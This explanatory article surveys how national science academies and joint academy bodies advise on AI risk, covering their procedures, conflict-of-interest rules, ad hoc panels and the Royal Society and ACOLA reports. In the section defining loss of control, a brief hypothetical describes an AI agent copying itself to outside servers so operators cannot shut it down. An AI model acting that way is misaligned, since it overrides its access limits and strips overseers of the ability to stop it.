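# National science academy reports and joint academy statements on AI risk

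## What science academies are and what they publish

A science academy is a self-governing body of scientists that elects its new members and advises governments and the public. Academies have long advised on subjects such as vaccines, energy and climate. Since the mid-2010s they have also advised on artificial intelligence (AI), sometimes at a government's request and sometimes on their own initiative.

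Science academies elect members for their past research, in any field of science. At the Royal Society, the UK's national academy, existing Fellows nominate around 800 candidates a year, and the Society elects up to 73 Fellows and up to 24 Foreign Members for life. The only criterion is excellence in science, and the intake of over 90 researchers announced in May 2026 included a palaeontologist (Royal Society, 2026). An academy that takes on a question about AI therefore has to look for people who know the subject, and it often finds them outside its own membership.

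### The bodies

Science academies all elect their members and govern themselves. Their advisory roles and funding sources differ a good deal from country to country.

The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine (the National Academies) are three US academies that give advice jointly. An Act of Congress created the National Academy of Sciences in 1863 as a private institution outside government to advise the nation on science and technology. The academies of engineering and medicine followed under the same charter in 1964 and 1970. These dates come from the opening pages of the National Academies' *Vaccine Risk Monitoring and Evaluation* (2025), which also gives the institution's standard definitions of its publications. According to the National Academy of Sciences, more than 6,000 experts, both members and non-members, volunteer for the National Academies' study committees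 each year.

The Royal Society is an adviser, a charity that funds researchers and publishes journals, and a fellowship of about 1,800 people. The International Science Council, a worldwide association of scientific bodies, traces its purpose to founding charters of the 1660s.

Four physicians founded the Leopoldina in Schweinfurt in 1652, but it became Germany's national academy only in 2008, after the federal and state governments agreed to give it that status. The Leopoldina's *The German National Academy of Sciences at a Glance* (2025) reports that the federal research ministry provides 80% of the academy's funding and the state of Saxony-Anhalt provides 20%. A member proposes each candidate and the academy's Presidium elects new members, so the government funders have no vote on who joins. The Leopoldina has around 1,700 members and describes its special tasks as representing German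 science abroad and advising politicians and the public.

In Australia and Canada, academies set up joint councils for interdisciplinary advice. The Australian Council of Learned Academies (ACOLA) brings together five academies, which cover science, social sciences, humanities, technology and engineering, and health and medicine. ACOLA's *Our History* traces its history to 1970. According to ACOLA's *Member Academies*, the Australian government formally recognises all five under its higher education law.

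Three Canadian academies incorporated what became the Council of Canadian Academies in 2002. In 2005 the federal government gave it a ten-year grant of 30 million Canadian dollars. By 2017 the council had completed 36 assessments, and the federal government had paid for 32 of them, according to ISED's *Evaluation of the Council of Canadian Academies* (2018), a review by the Canadian department for innovation and science. To protect the volunteer panels that write the assessments, the council keeps sponsors out of the drafting and does not let them propose changes before release.

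The European Commission receives scientific advice in two steps. SAPEA (Science Advice for Policy by European Academies), a consortium of academy networks, reviews the evidence, and a group of seven Chief Scientific Advisors then makes policy recommendations. SAPEA draws on some 120 academies in more than 40 countries. Its composition has varied. One record in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists six networks, while another lists five and omits the European Academies Science Advisory Council (EASAC).

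Academies also work together across borders. Ahead of each year's G7 summit, the science academies of the member countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US) prepare recommendations for the leaders as Science7, or S7. A larger group, the S20, does the same for the G20. The InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of 150 academies, does not sign the S7 texts but has studied them in *A comparative analysis of themes across S- and G-Statements* (2024).

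### What they publish

A publication with an academy's name on the cover does not necessarily express the academy's view. The table lists the main kinds of publication roughly in order of authority, though parts of the order are debatable. For example, a joint statement has the backing of more academies than a consensus study, but it is only a few pages long and has room for little evidence.

| Publication | Who answers for the content | May it recommend? |
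|---|---|---|
| Consensus study | The committee and the National Academies | Yes, and it usually does |
| Working-group report | The group, and the body that appoints it and publishes the report | Depends on the body |
| Joint statement | The academies that sign it | Yes |
| Rapid expert consultation | The named authors | No policy recommendations |
| Workshop proceedings | Each speaker, for his or her own remarks | Not collectively |
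| Editorial | The people who sign it | Yes, in their own names |

In a **consensus study**, an expert committee agrees on findings, conclusions and recommendations, and outside experts review the report before release. The report represents the position of the National Academies only on its statement of task, the written questions that define what the committee may address. In their review guidelines, the National Academies ask reviewers to check that the committee has answered every part of the statement of task and has not gone beyond it. If the statement of task leaves out a particular AI risk, the absence of that risk from the report does not mean the committee found it to be small.

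Other academies and councils appoint working groups or panels, whose **working-group reports** differ in whether they may recommend action. The Leopoldina sets up working groups or ad hoc commissions, alone or with partner academies, puts their findings through its own peer review and sends the results to decision makers. Its brochure uses the word "recommendations". The description of the academy that accompanies its press material on AlphaGalileo, a research news service, is more cautious, stating that the academy outlines options for action and elected politicians decide. The Canadian council's panels assess the state of the evidence and draw conclusions but make no recommendations, as ISED notes. SAPEA working groups also only assess the evidence, because the Chief Scientific Advisors make the recommendations. The lack of recommendations in a Canadian assessment, compared with a US consensus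 study, therefore does not by itself indicate indifference.

A **joint statement** is a short text with recommendations that several academies sign together, so each of them has to accept the wording. The InterAcademy Partnership describes the S7 and S20 statements as the consensus of the leading national academies on pressing global issues.

The National Academies also have a faster format, the **rapid expert consultation**, in which a few subject experts write on a narrow topic and the institution reviews the text before release. The authors are responsible for the content and may not make policy recommendations. In *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity*, Bliss, England and Vigna (2026) carry "authorship responsibility" for the text, and only England lists one of the three academies among his affiliations. A rapid consultation still has a statement of task, and for this one the National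 Academies asked for an assessment of what AI means for the cybersecurity landscape, including its uses in defence.

The ban on recommendations is looser in practice than it sounds. In the press release for the consultation, *AI will elevate near term cybersecurity risks*, Galvin (2026) writes that the baseline level of cybersecurity across society "must rise", and goes on to name stronger security practices and better sharing of threat intelligence. Most people would call that a recommendation. It is weaker than one in a consensus study, because it directs no particular agency to act and the institution has not adopted it as its position.

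**Workshop proceedings** are the easiest to misread. The National Academies' *Workshops* page defines a workshop as a public-facing event that brings together a range of participants to explore topics of mutual interest. The proceedings record what those participants said. The other participants, the planning committee and the National Academies don't endorse any of it, and reviewers are instructed to flag any sentence that a reader might mistake for a consensus. But the volume is still published under the institution's name, so people can easily repeat one speaker's striking remark as something "the National Academies found".

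An **editorial** is an opinion article. One that the National Academies publicised in May 2024 called for human accountability and responsibility to protect scientific integrity as researchers take up AI. It carries only the authority of the people who signed it, however eminent they are.

### The risks in question

**Frontier AI** means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model at the frontier when a committee first meets may be well behind it by the time the committee publishes its report.

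**Catastrophic risk** is the possibility of harm, from any cause, on the scale of mass deaths or the breakdown of essential systems. An example would be a pandemic that kills millions after a terrorist group uses an AI model to help design the virus.

One such cause is **misuse**, when people deliberately use AI to do harm. Cybercrime is the clearest example. Nadya Bliss, who co-wrote the 2026 consultation, recalls in ASU News' *AI is a cybersecurity problem — and also a solution* (2026) that launching a sophisticated attack used to take a pretty sophisticated attacker. AI weakens that requirement. Suppose a criminal with little programming skill gets a model to write the code for breaking into a hospital's patient records. This would be serious for the patients, but far from a catastrophe. The virus in the previous example is also misuse, but far more severe.

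**Loss of control** means that AI systems act outside human direction in ways people cannot easily correct or stop. It can happen without anyone intending harm. For example, an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks on its own, might have access to a company's computers and copy its software to servers elsewhere. If its operators then tried to shut it down, they might not be able to find all the copies. Whether that became a catastrophe would depend on what the copies could do.

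Most academy reports on AI deal with problems such as reliability, bias and employment, which can arise without a malicious user or a system escaping human direction. Reliability concerns whether a system does its job correctly, for example whether a program that reads X-rays misses tumours. Bias concerns whether it works equally well for everyone or, say, misses more tumours in women than in men. The worry about employment is that the program may work so well that the hospital needs fewer radiologists.

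The boundary is not perfectly clean, because reliability failures can also kill, especially in safety-critical systems, which are engineered systems whose failure can physically harm people, property or the environment. If a driverless car fails to detect a pedestrian, its makers can take it off the road and correct the software. People have no such ready remedy after a loss of control, in the sense used above. The distinction matters because an academy can write at length about "AI safety" and mean only reliability failures.

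The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence* page, which collects the institution's news on the subject, gives a rough idea of where its attention has gone. The page has 31 dated items from March 2022 to April 2026. Four are about health and medicine, three about electricity supply, and many of the rest about AI as a tool for research, in fields such as weather forecasting. One headline, on biosecurity, mentions misuse, and another, from 2022, is about keeping human control over systems that contain AI. No headline mentions catastrophe. Headlines are a crude measure, however, and a news page is not a catalogue of reports.

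The InterAcademy Partnership compared the themes of academy statements with those of the G7 and G20 leaders' own declarations between 2013 and 2023. The academies were first to raise several themes, but AI first appeared in the leaders' declarations in 2016 and in the academies' statements in 2018. The partnership suggests that the academies may have been responding to politicians' interest in AI, whereas they had helped to create interest in other themes. These dates show when AI was first mentioned, not when it was assessed, and a two-year delay would matter little if the advice were still current when it arrived. That is hard to assume with AI. The academies' work since 2015 should therefore be judged both on what it concluded about the risks of AI and on whether those conclusions came in time to be useful.

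## How an academy study is made and how it differs from an ad hoc panel

An academy's conclusions about AI, and how soon it reaches them, depend a good deal on how it produces its reports. The National Academies' consensus study is a useful example because a US law regulates part of the procedure and outside critics have examined it closely.

Some of the most prominent assessments of AI risk come from ad hoc panels, which are expert groups that governments or other bodies set up outside any standing academy to assess one subject. Their members and methods can be very different from those of an academy committee.

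### The question and the committee

A consensus study usually begins with a sponsor. The main sponsors are federal agencies, but state agencies, foundations and other private bodies also pay for studies, and the National Academies can draw on their own endowment. The idea for a study often comes from Congress. *Ensuring Independence and Objectivity at The National Academies* (Goozner and Maudlin, 2006), a critical report for a US consumer health group, describes legislators who request studies in the hope of supporting a law or delaying a regulation. Agencies also use studies to settle disputes with each other. One committee studied perchlorate, a rocket fuel ingredient, when the Defense Department and the Environmental Protection Agency disagreed about how much pollution should trigger a large clean-up.

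Staff and board members work out the study's statement of task, length and cost with the sponsor. A committee of the governing board must then approve the task, work plan and budget. According to *Our Study Process*, the National Academies' description of the procedure as of 2016, the task often changes at this step, and the institution occasionally turns the study down. After approval, the sponsor has no control over how the study committee does its work.

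The sponsor can therefore best influence a study before it starts. An agency that asks whether AI can detect faults in power lines will get a report about power lines, even if some committee members are more worried about something else.

The scope of a study can change after work begins, for example because of new developments, but the National Academies' current statement of principles requires all the sponsors to agree to any substantive change. The same principles rule out work for which there is not enough evidence. A few years ago, a proposal to study loss of control might not have met that requirement. The National Academies also avoid projects that would require them to make value judgments, and sponsors that people might see as advocates for a particular outcome.

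Staff then collect suggestions for committee members and recommend a list. The president of the National Academy of Sciences approves a provisional version, which the public can comment on. Members serve without pay and as individuals, so an engineer from a software company does not represent the company. At the first meeting, members discuss the committee's balance and any conflicts of interest. The institution gives its final approval only after this discussion.

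The National Academies' *Policy on Composition and Balance, Conflicts of Interest, and Independence* (2021) separates opinions from conflicts of interest. People with strong opinions may serve on a committee if they are open to learning something that could change their minds, and the institution may add members with opposing views. A conflict of interest is financial. It exists when the committee's work could directly and predictably affect the finances of a member, the member's partner or dependent child, or an organisation with which the member has certain current ties, such as a job or paid consulting.

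Suppose a committee is studying the regulation of AI models. Under the 2021 rules:

- an engineer who works for a company that sells such models has a conflict;
- a professor who owns $20,000 of the company's shares also has one, but a professor who owns $10,000 of them does not, because the rules ignore assets below $15,000;
- an engineer who left the company two years ago and kept no shares can serve, but has to disclose the job;
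- a professor with a research grant from the company can serve if the company awarded the grant on merit and placed no restrictions on the research or its publication.

The institution can still appoint someone with a conflict if the conflict is "unavoidable", meaning that it has failed to find an available person with the necessary expertise and no conflict. It must disclose the conflict when it forms the committee, on its website and in the report. The exception could matter a lot for AI, because the companies that build frontier models hold much of the detailed knowledge about them.

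People who work for the sponsor face separate limits. They may serve only if they bring unique expertise, have no part in the sponsor's decisions on the subject, and neither compromise the committee's independence nor appear to. Scientists at government laboratories often meet these conditions, but senior officials who make policy do not.

### Evidence, drafting and review

Committees gather evidence from published research, outside submissions and meetings that are generally open to the public. They keep what outsiders give them in a file that anyone can ask to see. They deliberate in private to keep sponsors and interest groups from influencing the findings, and the public gets only a brief summary of each closed meeting.

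A study committee can hold most of its meetings in private. A committee on the links between extreme weather and climate change had opened four of its 36 meetings to the public, according to a letter to the National Academies from the US House Science Committee (2026).

All committee members have to approve the draft. According to the 2016 description, any member has the right to issue a dissenting opinion. The shorter description on the National Academy of Engineering's website does not mention this right, but that probably means little, because it leaves out most of the detail on committees. A member who sees a catastrophic risk in AI and cannot persuade the rest of the committee must therefore either accept milder wording or disagree in public.

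The draft next goes to outside reviewers. The committee reads their comments without knowing who wrote them, and must respond to them but does not have to accept them. One or two independent experts, called monitors, decide whether the responses are good enough, and the institution's Office of Peer Review gives final approval. The National Academies then send the report to the sponsor, who has no opportunity to suggest changes, and release it to the public. The reviewers' names become public when the report is released, but their comments remain confidential.

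In their review guidelines, the National Academies ask reviewers to judge whether the evidence and arguments are sound, not whether they agree with the findings. The committee must keep to the statement of task, stay within its expertise, acknowledge uncertainty, and address each recommendation to someone with the power to act on it. For example, a committee could recommend that the Department of Energy test a certain kind of model, but a call for humanity to slow down AI development would probably not pass review.

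Under the guidelines, committees should also avoid advocacy and identify any conclusion that rests mainly on a value judgment. For example, a committee might find that a new AI model could help a terrorist make a virus. The committee can use evidence to assess how much the model would help, but deciding whether the benefits of releasing it are worth the danger also requires a value judgment. The committee may make that judgment if its task covers it, but it has to present it as a judgment and give its reasons. A cautious committee may prefer to leave the decision to politicians.

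These criteria make it hard for a committee to publish an alarming claim without support. They may also discourage it from discussing a severe risk when there is still little evidence, even though the guidelines allow for uncertainty.

### What the law requires

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 regulates outside committees that advise US federal agencies. Congress originally excluded the National Academy of Sciences. Animal rights groups sued over a guide to the care of research animals, and in January 1997 a federal appeals court ruled that the Act covered the academy. The academy objected that it would lose its independence from the government. In December 1997, as Goozner and Maudlin recount, Congress responded by adding a section to the Act for the academy.

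That section, number 15 of the original Act, is now section 1014 of title 5 in the U.S. Code's *Requirements relating to National Academy of Sciences*. It restricts the agencies rather than the academy. An agency may not use the advice of a committee that the academy created under an agreement with an agency unless the committee was free of actual government management or control. The academy must also:

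- publish the names and short biographies of committee members and give the public a chance to comment;
- make its best efforts to exclude people with relevant conflicts of interest, unless it finds a conflict unavoidable and promptly discloses it;
- make its best efforts to keep the membership fairly balanced and to ensure that the report reflects its own independent judgment;
- open its data-gathering meetings to the public and publish summaries of the others;
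- publish the final report and the names of the main outside reviewers.

There are exceptions for material that the government may keep secret under freedom of information law. If a report on AI and weapons contained such material, the academy would have to publish a shorter version without it.

The law gives the academy a lot of discretion to decide what fair balance means and which conflicts are unavoidable. It also does not cover studies funded solely by a foundation. This gap may be small in practice because, according to the National Academies' *Consensus Studies* page, consensus studies in general fall under policies that follow section 15.

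Academies outside the United States set their own rules for approving a text. The Royal Society and the Leopoldina each publish the work of groups they appoint. Any academy asked to sign an S7 statement can refuse to sign until the wording is changed. The InterAcademy Partnership (IAP) decided against rigid conflict-of-interest rules for its own study panels. It reasoned that the most competent people often hold several positions, some of which could look like a conflict but also give them useful insight.

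### Two ad hoc panels

The *International AI Safety Report* originated at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in the UK, where governments asked for a shared scientific account of advanced AI. The first edition appeared in January 2025 and the second, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in February 2026.

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the report and is ultimately responsible for it. He leads a team of more than 30 writers, who have full discretion over the content. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members to a separate Expert Advisory Panel, which gives only technical feedback. The writers use this feedback where they think it appropriate. They do not have to negotiate a consensus with the governments, and a disclaimer states that the report does not necessarily represent the views of the chair or any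 government.

However, nine of the 14 people in the secretariat work for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The other five are from Mila, a research institute in Quebec with which Bengio is affiliated.

The list of reviewers is also much broader than for an academy study. It includes 18 companies, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, whose products the report assesses. Under the National Academies' rules, an employee of one of these companies would normally have a conflict of interest as a committee member, although a reviewer has less power than an author. The civil society reviewers include the Royal Society and the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences. The list does not show what comments they made or whether the writers accepted them, so it is not evidence that the Royal Society endorsed the report.

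The writers can change the report's scope between editions. In 2026 they narrowed it to risks that arise at the frontier of AI and dropped subjects that the 2025 edition had covered, such as bias, privacy and copyright. A National Academies committee could not have made such a change without going back to its sponsors.

The United Nations General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 and appoints its 40 members to three-year terms. The members come from all five UN regional groups, serve in a personal capacity, and promise not to take instructions from any government. The panel must produce an annual report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it, and present the report at a UN dialogue on AI governance.

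The panel first met in March 2026 and published its first report in July, after meeting once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes the members' agreement as a broad consensus, and members are not all expected to endorse every point. This standard is looser than that of a consensus study, in which every author approves the text. The panel planned to consult outside experts more widely after the preliminary report.

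A UN office coordinates the secretariat. The governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and a private donor, the Omidyar Network Fund, provided the money. To protect the panel's independence, the staff who help with editing and drafting answer to the panel on matters of substance.

The two panels overlap. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel with Maria Ressa of the Philippines, and two of its other members, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, are senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*. If both panels reach the same conclusion, their opinions are not entirely independent.

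| | National Academies consensus study | *International AI Safety Report* | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who commissions it? | Usually a federal agency, sometimes at the request of Congress | Governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit | UN General Assembly |
| Who chooses the experts? | The National Academies, with public comment | Governments and international organisations nominate the advisers; the chair leads a separate writing team | UN General Assembly |
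| Who reviews the text? | Outside experts, anonymous to the committee | Subject experts, the nominated advisers, senior advisers, companies and civil society groups | The panel itself, with wider consultation after the preliminary report |
| Does it recommend policy? | Usually | No | No |
| How often is it renewed? | No fixed schedule | About once a year so far | Every year |

An academy needs a new study to return to a subject. For example, the National Academies published a report on extreme weather and climate change in 2016 and in 2024 set up a committee to update it. Both ad hoc panels, by contrast, have a standing mandate that covers the risks of AI in general, so they were able to include loss of control without waiting for a sponsor to ask about it, and both did. But neither panel can recommend what anyone should do.

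### Criticism of the academies' independence

The National Academies claim on their *Process* page to have full autonomy and to be free from undue influence by sponsors, donors or other interested parties. The rules support this claim fairly well for sponsors, at least once a study has started. Most of the published criticism is about the other interested parties, especially companies with a stake in the outcome.

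Goozner and Maudlin checked 320 people on 21 committees and found that at least 56 of them, or 18%, had a financial tie within the previous five years to a company or industry relevant to their committee's subject. They also counted at least 66 members with a record of positions favourable to industry, compared with nine who worked for or were closely identified with environmental or public interest groups. Their definition of a conflict was wider than the institution's because it included past ties. They did not assess the quality of any report and accepted that nobody could know whether committees without conflicts would have given better advice.

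Nine of the 19 panel members for a 2011 study of pain treatment had current or recent connections to makers of narcotic painkillers, according to an investigation described by BioEdge, a bioethics news site. Critics also alleged that members of the committee behind a 2016 report on genetically engineered crops had conflicts of interest.

In April 2017 The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that the National Academies were toughening their conflict-of-interest rules, which dated from 2003. According to Taylor's *National Academies Revise Conflict of Interest Policy*, two changes took effect immediately: the institution began to print committee members' conflicts of interest in the reports as well as online, and it held its staff to the same rules as committee members. The National Academies' *October 2024 Policy Statement on Objectivity Independence and Excellence* (2024) repeated the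 commitment on staff.

The National Academies denied that the criticism had prompted the changes. Their spokesman called the review routine and said the institution fully stood behind the crops report. The crops committee also rejected the allegation in a letter to the Chronicle, which appears in the Genetic Literacy Project's *National Academies of Sciences rebuke claim 2016 GMO crops report ‘tainted’*. The 2017 changes mainly improved disclosure and did not exclude more people from committees.

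In another case, in February 2021, a National Academies committee advised Congress not to make drug companies refund the cost of medicine wasted because vials are too large. The Project On Government Oversight, a US watchdog group, found that at least seven of the 14 members had current or past ties to drug companies that the report did not mention. One of the seven was a paid expert witness for a drug company while he sat on the committee. Two other members had conflicts that the National Academies had disclosed as unavoidable.

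The National Academies adopted the policy described above seven months later. Under it, current work as an expert witness for a company is a conflict if the committee's work could directly and predictably affect the company's finances. Members must also disclose relevant ties from the past five years. POGO considered this inadequate and proposed 11 reforms, including abolishing the $15,000 threshold, excluding people with relevant ties from the past ten years, and requiring the institution to disclose its own funding from interested companies.

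POGO also objected to the exemption for research grants that companies award on merit and without restrictions. None of these disputes was about AI, but under the same exemption a computer scientist could depend on an AI company's grants for much of her research and still sit on a committee that assesses the company's models. However, POGO's ten-year rule would also exclude many people who have recently built such models, which might make the committee more independent but less knowledgeable about the subject.

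In 2026 Republican leaders of the House Science Committee raised a different objection, that members of the committee on extreme weather had links to non-profit groups that support lawsuits over climate change. They pointed out that financial conflicts can disqualify a member, whereas members only have to disclose professional, political and legal ones. That description broadly matches the 2021 policy. In a study of AI, the policy would allow board members of groups that campaign for or against strict regulation to serve.

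The Republican leaders also wrote that the National Academies appeared to have relaxed their conflict-of-interest rules in January 2025, but in the same letter they asked how the new version differed from the old one, so the accusation needs more support. They suggested oversight similar to that under the Federal Advisory Committee Act. Section 1014 already requires balance, public notice and open data-gathering meetings, but opening the deliberations as well would be a real change.

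House Science Committee leaders requested documents from the National Academies, which provided some and withheld others as privileged or confidential. The leaders then demanded the rest by 31 July (*SST Leaders Press National Academies for Requested Documents in Ongoing Oversight Investigation*, 2026).

A week after that deadline, the National Academy of Sciences' *NAS to Conduct Process Review of Chapter in Reference Manual* (2026) announced an independent review of how a chapter on climate science was produced. The chapter was part of a manual for judges that the academy produced with the Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the US federal courts. The academy took the chapter off its website during the review. It stressed that the review concerned its own procedures, not the validity of climate science.

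Pielke (2026), in *“Behind the Scenes” at the National Academies*, gives a critic's account based on emails that House investigators released. According to Pielke, the National Academies invited a lawyer to write the chapter, and his firm represents cities and counties suing fossil fuel companies. The Federal Judicial Center removed him as an author over a possible conflict of interest, but he kept helping to draft it.

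The chapter was not a consensus study, so its removal does not show that the safeguards for those studies failed. But the removal is hard to reconcile with the principles of the National Academies, which include a promise not to take down past reports that have passed review. The rules for consensus studies protect well against a sponsor who wants to rewrite a report, but less well against Congress, which can investigate the institution and controls the budgets of the agencies that pay for most of its work.

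## 2015–2019: the first reports, on machine learning as a narrow technology

The first long academy reports on AI appeared in the UK in 2017 and in Australia and New Zealand in 2019. At that time an AI system usually did one job, such as labeling photographs, translating a sentence or playing a board game.

### What AI could do at the time

Most of the progress came from machine learning, in which a computer learns a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. To make a spam filter, for example, engineers give the computer thousands of emails that people have sorted into spam and non-spam, and it learns which words and senders tend to go with spam.

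The Royal Society's *Machine learning* (2017) describes what these systems could do. In one image-labelling contest, their accuracy rose from 72% in 2010 to 96% in 2015, which was better than human accuracy on the same task. Speech recognition had become accurate enough for phone assistants such as Siri, and machine translation was good enough for mobile apps.

The most famous result was in Go, an ancient Chinese board game. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a system from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Go has far too many possible moves for a computer to search through them as IBM's Deep Blue did to win at chess in 1997, so DeepMind trained AlphaGo on 30 million moves from human games and then had it play thousands of games against itself. A human player would have had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing some of its decisive moves.

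The Society also described the systems' limits. Many needed huge numbers of labelled examples, and they struggled to apply what they had learned to a different kind of problem. They also lacked the common sense that usually keeps people from doing much damage when they reach the limits of their expertise, so they could fail badly when they reached their own.

For these reasons the Society called machine learning "narrow AI". It wrote that AI with fully human abilities was "still some time from being delivered" and that nobody could be sure when it would be possible. Few computer scientists would have objected to this in 2017. The forecast is also hard to test because it gives no date.

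### Who wrote the Royal Society report

The Society began the project on its own initiative in November 2015 and published the report on 25 April 2017. The report assessed the potential of machine learning over the next five to ten years, which kept it focused on real products and left little room for speculation about much more capable systems.

Peter Donnelly, a statistician who directed a genetics research centre at Oxford, chaired the 14-member working group. Only five members were listed as Fellows of the Society. The others included a law professor, computer scientists and a robotics researcher.

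By publication, four of the 14 members worked for companies that developed or used machine learning. Demis Hassabis ran DeepMind, and three of the academics took jobs with technology companies during the project: Yee-Whye Teh at DeepMind, Neil Lawrence at Amazon and Zoubin Ghahramani at Uber. Members declared potential conflicts of interest and served as individuals. Under the current rules of the US National Academies, at least some of these jobs would probably count as conflicts. It is not clear from the list of members who argued for what, so the list is not evidence that the companies shaped the conclusions.

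Four outside reviewers checked the report's technical content and presentation. The Society did not ask them to endorse the conclusions. Its governing Council approved the report.

### What the public thought

The Society wanted to know what people in the UK made of machine learning, and commissioned the polling company Ipsos MORI to find out. Ipsos MORI's *Public views of Machine Learning* (2017) describes three pieces of research:

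- a survey, for which interviewers questioned 978 people in their homes in January and February 2016;
- discussion events, with two in London and Birmingham that each lasted a Friday evening and a full Saturday, and shorter evening groups in Oxford and Huddersfield;
- an online community, which had 244 members according to Hobson, a blogger who wrote about the results.

Only 9% of people surveyed had heard the term "machine learning", and 3% felt they knew at least a fair amount about it. However, 89% had heard of at least one of eight uses, such as computers that recognise speech. People were evenly split on whether the technology's benefits outweighed its risks.

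Opinions of machine learning depended a lot on its use. Hobson reports that only 22% thought the benefits of military robots that make their own decisions outweighed the risks. At the discussion events, everyone supported using algorithms to detect fraud. Participants saw the greatest potential in health care, as long as human doctors remained involved, and didn't see the point of machine-written poetry.

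Participants worried mainly that the technology might harm them, replace them, make their lives less personal, or restrict their choices, for example by putting them in the wrong category. They often brought up job losses, although the organisers had not planned to cover employment in detail.

The discussions used eight case studies, on health, social care, marketing, transport, finance, crime, education and art. None involved an AI system that its operators could no longer control, or one that helped someone build a weapon. The discussions therefore provide very little evidence of whether the public feared either.

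### What the Royal Society recommended

Most of the recommendations were about helping the UK benefit from machine learning. The Society thought the country had excellent researchers but too few people with the right skills and not enough usable data.

It recommended that the government publish more public sector data in machine-readable formats. For datasets too sensitive to publish, it suggested giving specific users access under binding legal limits, and cited UK Biobank as an example.

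The report recommended that schools teach the key ideas of machine learning within five years and that the government consider funding new master's courses. It also called for more PhD places, an immigration policy that would let researchers come to the UK, and ethics training for postgraduate students in the field. It warned that universities urgently needed ways to recruit and keep leading researchers, a problem illustrated by the careers of three members of its working group.

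The Society recommended that research funders support work on seven subjects where progress would affect public confidence: interpretability, robustness, privacy, fairness, causality, human-machine interaction and security. This recommendation is the part of the report closest to what people now call AI safety.

The Society opposed regulating machine learning as such, for three reasons. Machine learning algorithms are just computer programs, and nobody would suggest one set of rules for them all. Most uses, such as planning a journey or running a warehouse, are uncontroversial. And the difficult questions differ between sectors, so existing regulators are better placed to answer them. A medical regulator, for example, already knows how to test a diagnostic device. The Society did want a new framework for governing data, and was working on one with the British Academy, the UK's academy for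 the humanities and social sciences.

Ipsos MORI's participants were less certain, and found it hard to form a general view because the technology had so many uses. Most expected the government to be involved somehow, and they tended to prefer one or more independent, publicly funded regulators.

### Bias, black boxes and control

The Society explained two ways a machine learning system can be unfair. The first is by copying human prejudice. If a company trains a program to sort job applications using past decisions by managers who favoured men, the program will probably learn to favour men too. Removing gender from the data may not help, because other details can reveal it indirectly.

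The second is harder to deal with, because the system has made no mistake. A bank's program might correctly find that older borrowers are more likely to default on a mortgage. People may still decide that refusing them a loan because of their age is discrimination. The Society suggested research into algorithms whose results have no correlation with characteristics such as ethnicity.

Many systems are also "black boxes", meaning that they give accurate answers but no one can explain how. The Society described a model that predicted which pneumonia patients were most at risk. The model rated patients who also had asthma as low risk because they had survived more often in the training data. They had done so because doctors treated them more intensively. A hospital that trusted the model could have given these patients too little care. Researchers caught the error because they could examine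 how the model used each piece of information. The Society added that publishing a program's code would not solve the problem, since the code does not show what the program has learned from its data.

Robustness was the subject closest to physical safety. Engineers normally test a system on data held back from its training. The Society pointed out two weaknesses in this method. The system may encounter conditions quite unlike the test data, and some systems keep learning after release, so the version people use is no longer the one engineers tested. As solutions, the Society discussed building systems that recognise unfamiliar conditions, raise an alert and behave more cautiously, and training systems for the worst possible data, though this can make them perform poorly in normal conditions.

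The report has a short section on "security and control", which is mostly about cyberattacks. The Society was concerned that a malicious person or a virus might take over large numbers of connected devices, such as phones and household appliances, and called for research to keep systems "under control of the rightful user". This is a different problem from loss of control. In one sentence, the Society also suggested research on the unintended consequences of machine learning systems and on how to design and control them. Read generously, this could cover loss of control, but the Society did not develop the point, and none of its recommendations mentions catastrophic risk.

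The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, about the dangers of AI that people cannot control, had already been a bestseller in 2014. Some of the press treated the report as a reply to such fears. IBTimes UK's *Will robots take over our jobs?* presented it as an antidote to scaremongering about AI and told readers that humans would always be in control, a promise that does not appear in the Society's recommendations.

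The Society compared several forecasts of automation's effect on jobs and found that they disagreed widely. One put 35% of UK jobs at high risk of automation over the coming decades, while another found that computers could already do over 70% of the tasks in 10% of jobs. They disagree partly because they measure different things. The Society expected that in many workplaces machine learning would change parts of people's jobs rather than replace whole jobs, at least in the short and medium term. It was more worried about who would gain from higher productivity, and asked society to give "urgent consideration" to sharing the benefits.

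### The Royal Society's follow-up work

In its 2017 report, the Society promised to explore legal responsibility for machine learning with senior judges, continue studying the effects on jobs, and hold more discussions with the public. In October 2017 it published a supplementary study, *Public views of machine learning* (Cameron and Maguire, 2017), which looked at "digital natives", people who have grown up with digital technology.

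In 2018 and 2019 the Society published again on AI, covering its effects on work, explainable AI, its use in scientific research, and how people portray it. The first three subjects continued from the 2017 report, which had covered jobs, black boxes and research. The work on portrayals was more of a departure. Stories about AI often feature robots that turn against their makers, so the Society had to discuss loss of control, if only as a theme in public debate.

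### The Australian and New Zealand reports

ACOLA, the joint council of the Australian academies, produced *The effective and ethical development of artificial intelligence* (Walsh, Levy and colleagues, 2019) at the request of Australia's Chief Scientist and the National Science and Technology Council, which advises the government. The report was meant to examine how AI might affect different parts of the economy, consider the ethical, legal and social questions, and assess what skills and infrastructure the country would need. It was part of a series that looked about a decade ahead. Earlier volumes covered energy storage, precision medicine and synthetic biology.

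Seven people wrote it. Toby Walsh, a computer scientist, and Neil Levy, a philosopher, were the co-chairs, and the other authors included an anthropologist, a sociologist and a surgeon. The range of disciplines shows in the text, which has more on inequality, culture and wellbeing than the Royal Society's. For example, the authors recommended considering measures of life satisfaction as well as GDP when judging whether AI has been good for the country.

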